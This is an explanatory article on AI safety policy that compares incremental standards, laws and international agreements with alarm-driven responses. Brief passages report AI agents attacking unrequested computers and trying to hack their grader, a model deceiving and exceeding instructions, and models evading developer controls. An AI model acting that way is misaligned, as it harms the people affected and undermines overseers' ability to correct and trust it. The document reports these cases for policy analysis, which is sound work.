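# Incremental AI safety standards and international agreements, compared with alarm-driven responses to AI risk

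## Gradual standards and alarm as responses to AI risk

AI safety policy consists of the rules, promises and agreements through which companies and governments try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about how fast to act. Some favour an incremental approach, which starts with modest rules that many can accept and tightens them as evidence and trust grow. Others warn that catastrophe may be close and ask for large measures quickly. The two camps overlap a good deal, because many who warn of catastrophe also ask for standards, and some who dislike such warnings still want regulation. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them.

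### Risks and benefits

Misuse is the AI risk that governments acknowledge most readily. A frontier model could help an attacker break into critical infrastructure or help a terrorist design a pathogen. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that government analysts have already documented hostile states using such models to automate cyberattacks, and that almost no government disputes the biological danger.

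Loss of control is more contested. It means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. In a partial example from the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident caused no injuries and little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm.

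Another danger is that a company, a government or a faction within either uses very capable AI to take power from everybody else. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) finds a corporate takeover hard to believe, since it would need a conspiracy among executives, researchers and security staff. He finds a government takeover scarier. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans than of AI causing extinction.

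Caution could also delay large benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He has a commercial interest in AI, but researchers who doubt his timetable also expect gains. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and potentially broadly beneficial, but they think the speed of this transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

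### The forms a rule can take

A safety standard is a written requirement on how developers build, test, secure or release AI, precise enough for someone to check whether they met it. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a framework with a separate tier for systems whose training took roughly 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computing work.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a developer has no legal duty to make. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like the access employees have. A law binds every developer within its scope, and the state can penalise those who break it. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training).

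International agreements can similarly be non-binding or binding. A declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit, sets out shared aims without creating legal duties. A binding agreement, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that many researchers find existing international efforts insufficient because so many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

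The incremental approach depends on a requirement being able to pass through several of these forms. Testing before release is an example. A US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The EU AI Act already places legal obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Scholefield and colleagues would go further and write audits into a treaty.

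The strictness of a compute threshold depends on where it is set and what it triggers, which can be a reporting duty or a ban. The EU imposes extra duties when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare would set a lower threshold, in one case 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU figure. One draft treaty would confine training above 10²³ FLOP to a single international laboratory and forbid it outright above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

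### What "alarm" means

An alarm-driven response is advocacy or policy that rests on warnings of imminent catastrophe and seeks large, rapid measures. Critics often call it "doomerism". Its supporters would say the urgency follows from the facts. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert this outcome. Anyone who accepts that extinction is the expected outcome will think a calm tone misleading.

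The word "alarm" can refer to a high estimate of the danger, an urgent tone or a drastic remedy such as a halt. People combine these in many ways, and much of the dispute comes from assuming that all three occur together.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely, even among specialists. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at large conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, but Hinton and Bengio now campaign on the danger while LeCun says he is not worried. Such figures are opinions, since there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate. *Ayn Rand Scores the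 Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissing Alexander's numbers as "moods with decimal points" in a public exchange between the two.

The figures also depend on what counts as disaster. Alexander considers a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the chance that the first AIs past that point will want to do so at 20 percent. If they do not, he sees a further 30 percent chance of some other permanent loss, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Treating the 30 percent as conditional on the first outcome not happening gives a 44 percent chance of one or the other (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30). The survey question covered extinction and disempowerment together, so its 10 percent and Alexander's 20 percent measure different things.

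People can support action on AI risk without thinking extinction is likely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety although he felt less concerned than its founder and did not know how worried he ought to be. Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that, with about eight billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

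Someone with a high estimate of AI risk can still reject the most drastic remedy. Alexander would like the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres and limit training to an agreed, slow rate, so that researchers can test each generation of models before release and monitor it afterwards. He is less hopeful about a complete halt, because improving technology would eventually let small groups outside both countries' control race ahead. He "nervously but committedly" supports more pause advocacy, though he worries that the strongest activism could turn into us-against-them politics or force through a badly designed pause.

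Amodei leans even further toward gradual measures, though his tone is hardly calm. In September he feared that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his plan begins with evaluators inside his own company.

### Four positions

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) makes the fullest case for gradual standards without alarm. She wants lawmakers to target failures they can observe, using tools from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity: mandatory robustness tests, a confidential database of near misses, and bodies that audit models. Lawmakers could then act without first settling how likely extinction is. She and a collaborator reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly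 with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes. The sample stops in November 2023, before AI agents could do much, so it reflects the field's habits better than its present problems.

Pinker (2026) also belongs here. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he finds most doom scenarios preposterous, though the letter's subtitle describes the dangers of AI as real. Robbins reads Pinker and Alexander as agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) provide much of the theory behind this position. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without behaving like a separate species.

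People who favour **urgent standards** want much the same instruments, sooner and with more force. Amodei calls his version pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk. His legislative outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing.

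António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, is at least as urgent, warning in GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026) that an unchecked race between the United States and China will lead to catastrophe. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX also responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which is part of what troubles its critics. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow.

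**A halt or an agreed slowdown.** MIRI's researchers are the best-known advocates of drastic measures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking one year since the book of that name, lists admirers from Steve Bannon to Yoshua Bengio, so the position does not follow party lines. Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, defends it in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a society that halted AI development would be unlikely to forget to start again. Alexander's agreed slowdown is a milder proposal in this group.

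Gradual and urgent standards differ mostly in who bears the burden of proof. Some treaty designers assume that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before they step in. Others, as Scholefield and colleagues report, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety first. Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal falls between the two. Development above a compute threshold could continue under audit, but a network of national AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks proved unacceptable.

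**Little or no new regulation.** President Donald Trump responded to the September calls for guardrails by saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). Both men have supported some measures, however. Trump had signed the June order on voluntary testing, which rejects mandatory licensing, and IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that Vance called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China.

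### How to compare the responses

The evidence that either approach lowers AI risk is indirect, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. It can only show whether developers changed what they do and whether the change removed a danger. Meeting a standard is weak proof that a danger was removed. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a developer could pass every required test and still release a dangerous model. Alarm takes more steps to have an effect, because a warning must change opinion, then policy, and then what developers do.

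Slowing AI development would delay medicines, slow growth and perhaps give a lead to states that do not slow down. It would also prolong dangers that AI might have helped to remove. Alexander, offering what he calls "fake numbers", supposes that during a 30-year pause humanity would face a 5 percent risk each of destroying itself through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. Together these nearly match his estimate of the risk from AI, though he regards a five-year pause as plainly worthwhile. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions are the bottleneck, a modest delay in the models would sacrifice fewer benefits than Amodei's forecasts suggest.

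Whether gradual standards can work in time depends partly on how soon the risks arrive. Kasirzadeh's model is aircraft safety, where simple inspections grew into strict rules over decades of learning from failures. Amodei's fear about the internet concerns what could happen within months. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. A gradual system also needs failures that people survive and that come early enough to learn from. Alexander estimates a 50 percent chance that, before AI passes the point of no return, a disaster or near-disaster will frighten the public as much as the September 11 attacks did.

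## How a safety practice becomes a standard and then a law

Rules for frontier AI often begin as one company's practice. Other companies may then promise to do the same, and experts may write the promise out as a detailed code. A standards body can turn it into a technical standard, and a legislature can make it compulsory. The practice of publishing a frontier safety framework has already gone through most of these steps. In this document, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and California made frameworks compulsory for large developers two years later, before any standards body had written a technical standard for them.

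### One company's policy

A company can adopt a framework without anyone's permission, which makes this the quickest stage. The idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came partly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Someone who worked on the idea with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safety. If a company has said publicly that it cannot safely train a certain kind of model without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to build them in time.

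Anthropic therefore wrote the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability described in advance, the company would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank because nobody knew what much stronger models would need.

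The threshold for chemical and biological weapons has mattered most in practice. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy sets no number for "significantly", so applying the threshold takes a good deal of judgement.

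Anthropic's tests for this ability range from quick checks of biological knowledge to more demanding controlled trials, such as one described in its May 2025 system card for the model Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only ordinary internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Making a working weapon takes much more than a better written plan, so the trial could not show that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not rule it out either, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

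The main safeguard is a pair of classifiers, smaller AI models that scan users' messages and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic's plans, published in October 2024, added three more safeguards. Access controls would give vetted users, such as safety testers, different permissions from the public. Slower monitoring would examine suspicious conversations afterward, and a response team would patch newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. ASL-3 also includes security measures against theft of the model's weights.

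The tests have since become harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A threshold can still work if the developer adds safeguards when in doubt, but it is less useful for persuading other companies or governments, which can cite the same doubt as a reason to wait.

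### A shared promise

Eight months after Anthropic's first policy, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China among them. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories.

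The signatories promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

That last promise is strict, and it spread the core of Anthropic's policy to companies on three continents. But each company chose its own thresholds, and governments gained no power to reject weak ones. The commitments also let companies withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose release would increase risk. The practice spread this widely in eight months partly because companies could sign without agreeing on much about what a good framework contains.

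The promise was only one reason that frameworks spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies by the time of the summit. Anthropic counts this as a success of its attempt to start a "race to the top", in which competitors try to match one another's safeguards.

### The European code

The European Union started with a law instead. Its AI Act already required frontier developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but an engineer could not tell from those words alone what to do. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the writing of a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) produced the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the AI Act, the experts say they finished nine months after they were appointed. The Commission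 published the code on 10 July 2025.

Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while the rest have to demonstrate it some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter concerns few companies because the European Commission applies it only to providers of models with systemic risk.

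The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments about what a framework must contain, but looser about publishing it. A signatory has to define levels of risk, explain why it considers a given level acceptable, and send its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also has to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public receives only a summary of the framework, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Regulators therefore learn more than they would from a company's website, but outside researchers may learn less.

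According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the legal duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it could shape what people outside Europe expect of frontier developers.

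### Technical standards

Under the AI Act, a code of practice is partly a stopgap until standards bodies produce something more permanent. These bodies are mostly private or semi-public organisations whose members are national institutes, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. The institutes send experts, many of them company employees, to the committees that draft the standards. The main international committee for AI is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

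An ISO/IEC standard begins as a proposal that the members vote on. A working group then writes drafts, collects comments from the national institutes and revises the text. The full draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process usually takes about three years and produces texts that competitors and rival states can all accept. This helps a practice spread but tends to favour general wording.

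ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard. It requires an organisation to have a management system in which it assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. The standard contains no capability thresholds and applies equally to a frontier developer and to a bank that uses a chatbot. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for managing AI risk, but not that its models are safe.

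In the EU, a standard can acquire legal force without becoming a law. The European Commission sends a formal request for a standard to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. Their joint AI committee writes the text, puts it out for public comment and submits it to the national standards institutes for a vote. If the Commission then finds that the standard meets its request, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Companies may prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty.

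This arrangement lets lawmakers set broad aims and leave the engineering to specialists, but it also makes the law depend on the specialists' timetable. The Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including permission to skip the final formal vote on a draft that had been approved at the comment stage, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The standard on quality management was the first to reach public comment, also in October 2025.

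Because of this delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, which were due to begin in August 2026. Companies would have until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The requested standards mainly concern these high-risk systems. Frontier developers have no harmonised standard for their safety frameworks, so the code of practice still guides those frameworks.

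China moves between law and standards more quickly. Its binding interim measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Six months later, the standards committee TC260 issued a technical document that set numerical requirements for the measures' general duties. For instance, a provider has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers have to pass inspection. The committee's work led to a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025.

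The Chinese standard is a recommendation, but providers use it to prepare the safety assessment that regulators expect before a public launch. Most of its tests cover forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. TC260 has addressed loss of control and weapons in its broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance. China has shown that a state can write checkable AI standards within months, though mainly for risks it already knew how to recognise.

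### The state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 1047's replacement, SB 53, as narrower and "light-touch", relying mainly on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

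Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than nine months after its introduction, and it took effect in January 2026. The law's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Legislators wanted to make publication a legal duty because some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient.

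A large developer now has to publish a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. It has to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. It also has to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Rules that apply only at release don't cover this risk, since a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

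But the law does not set developers' thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a demanding framework therefore has more to comply with than a company with a vague one. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls.

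New York also moved from a stricter bill to a milder law. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it. The amendments replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing with a revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

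The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's text, including its definition of catastrophic risk: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. New York also gives developers much less time to report an incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office before operating a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of running the office.

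| Text | Duty concerning the framework | Who it covers | Main deadlines | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (September 2023) | Publish it; do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Set by the company | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish one, with thresholds for intolerable risk | Companies that sign | Publish by the French summit in February 2025 | None |
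| EU code (July 2025) | Send it to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Publish and follow one that describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports in 15 days; changes published in 30 days | $1 million per violation |
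| New York's RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Publish and follow one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports in 72 hours; changes published in 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, even if its revenue is less than $500 million.

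The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $300 million under the EU rules, but no more than $1 million for a violation in California. The state laws may still matter because they forbid a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own framework. A state's attorney general can now act against a company for breaking a public promise that it could once have broken with only embarrassment.

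Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. Advocates of the incremental approach hope for this kind of sequence, in which each state starts from an existing text and adds to it. However, California and New York enacted their laws only after dropping the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, and Illinois's audits do not restore that power.

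SB 53 makes some provision for later tightening. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The legislators also noted that smaller companies might one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

### What companies changed in their frameworks

Companies were rewriting their frameworks while legislators were making them compulsory. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework that year. In September it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control.

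Anthropic has changed its policy most often, and it keeps a public record of the changes. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finding that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks ASL-3 addressed.

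Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made a larger change by separating what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

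Anthropic's reasons were that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed for stronger models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that defending model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also worried that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

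Anthropic has kept part of its old promise, with conditions. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their safety measures and delay if it has to. Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

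In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it grades itself on. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees.

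In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. It welcomes the new reports, though these still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made this change, but it did not prevent the change. The law lets a developer loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and its scaling policy remains voluntary. Requiring developers to have a framework is therefore a much weaker protection than requiring a particular safeguard. It does let the public see when a developer loosens its framework,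 and legislators who object can respond with a stricter rule.

### The White House accord

The most recent American rules are voluntary again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

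The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

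The signatories gave no dates in September, but Stan reports that they agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

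The accord has no fines and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But it calls for an external auditor, which neither California nor New York requires, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures. If Congress did so, companies would have a single national rule, which could be stricter or weaker than the state laws. For now, each company writes the minimum standards for its own controls and has not agreed to a deadline for the auditor to finish checking them.

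## How compliance is checked and how incidents change the rules

The auditors in the White House accord are one way to check whether a developer is keeping to a standard. Specialists call such a check a conformity assessment. Its strength depends on how much the checker can see and on what happens to a company that fails. The weakest check is a company's report on itself. In stronger checks, outsiders grade a company from public documents, test its models with its permission or audit its internal records. The strongest is an inspection by an official who can impose penalties. Frontier developers have mostly faced the weaker checks, so the best evidence on how checking works comes from other industries.

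### Self-reports

In a self-report, the developer tests its own model, writes up the results and decides whether to release the model. Everyone else sees only what the developer chooses to publish. The developer knows its systems better than any outsider, but it also loses money if a model fails the tests.

An internal check of this kind stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. On 28 September, the company confirmed that the launch would not go ahead because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it did worse on both counts than earlier models.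 Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* describes the decision as a delay, which leaves open the possibility of a repaired version.

The case shows that internal tests can find a serious fault and that a company will sometimes give up a launch date because of it. To judge the tests themselves, one would have to know how many other models passed them and how those models later behaved. OpenAI also confirmed its decision the day before it signed the White House accord, when politicians and reporters were paying close attention. It might choose differently under less scrutiny, with a competitor about to overtake it. Its leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had urged OpenAI to remove that power. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should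 not be making it.

The American chemical industry has a much longer record of self-reporting. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. For example, they required companies to keep reducing their waste but let them decide by how much, just as AI companies choose their own capability thresholds. Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the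 codes.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories have to file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the amount they would expect from its size and type of product, so that a plant would not look dirty merely because it was large.

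Members started out dirtier than their sectors and improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method, which in effect looks only at companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence therefore supports "no visible benefit" better than "harm". The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and members made real progress, but the comparison with non-members undermines any claim by the association that the programme was responsible. King and Lenox also mention a more favourable interpretation, that the programme turned public attention toward companies outside it and pushed them to improve.

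King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", though they had studied only one programme in detail. The chemical industry later moved in that direction, and by 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

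### Public scorecards

A scorecard compares companies publicly, so poor practice damages a company's reputation. The graders rely on published documents and what companies tell them in surveys, so they can underrate a careful company that is secretive and overrate a careless one that writes good documents.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from them. Fifteen companies made the promises in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The promises included red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for company documents published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each company on every indicator. They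 agreed in 76 percent of the 480 cases, and the whole group settled the rest.

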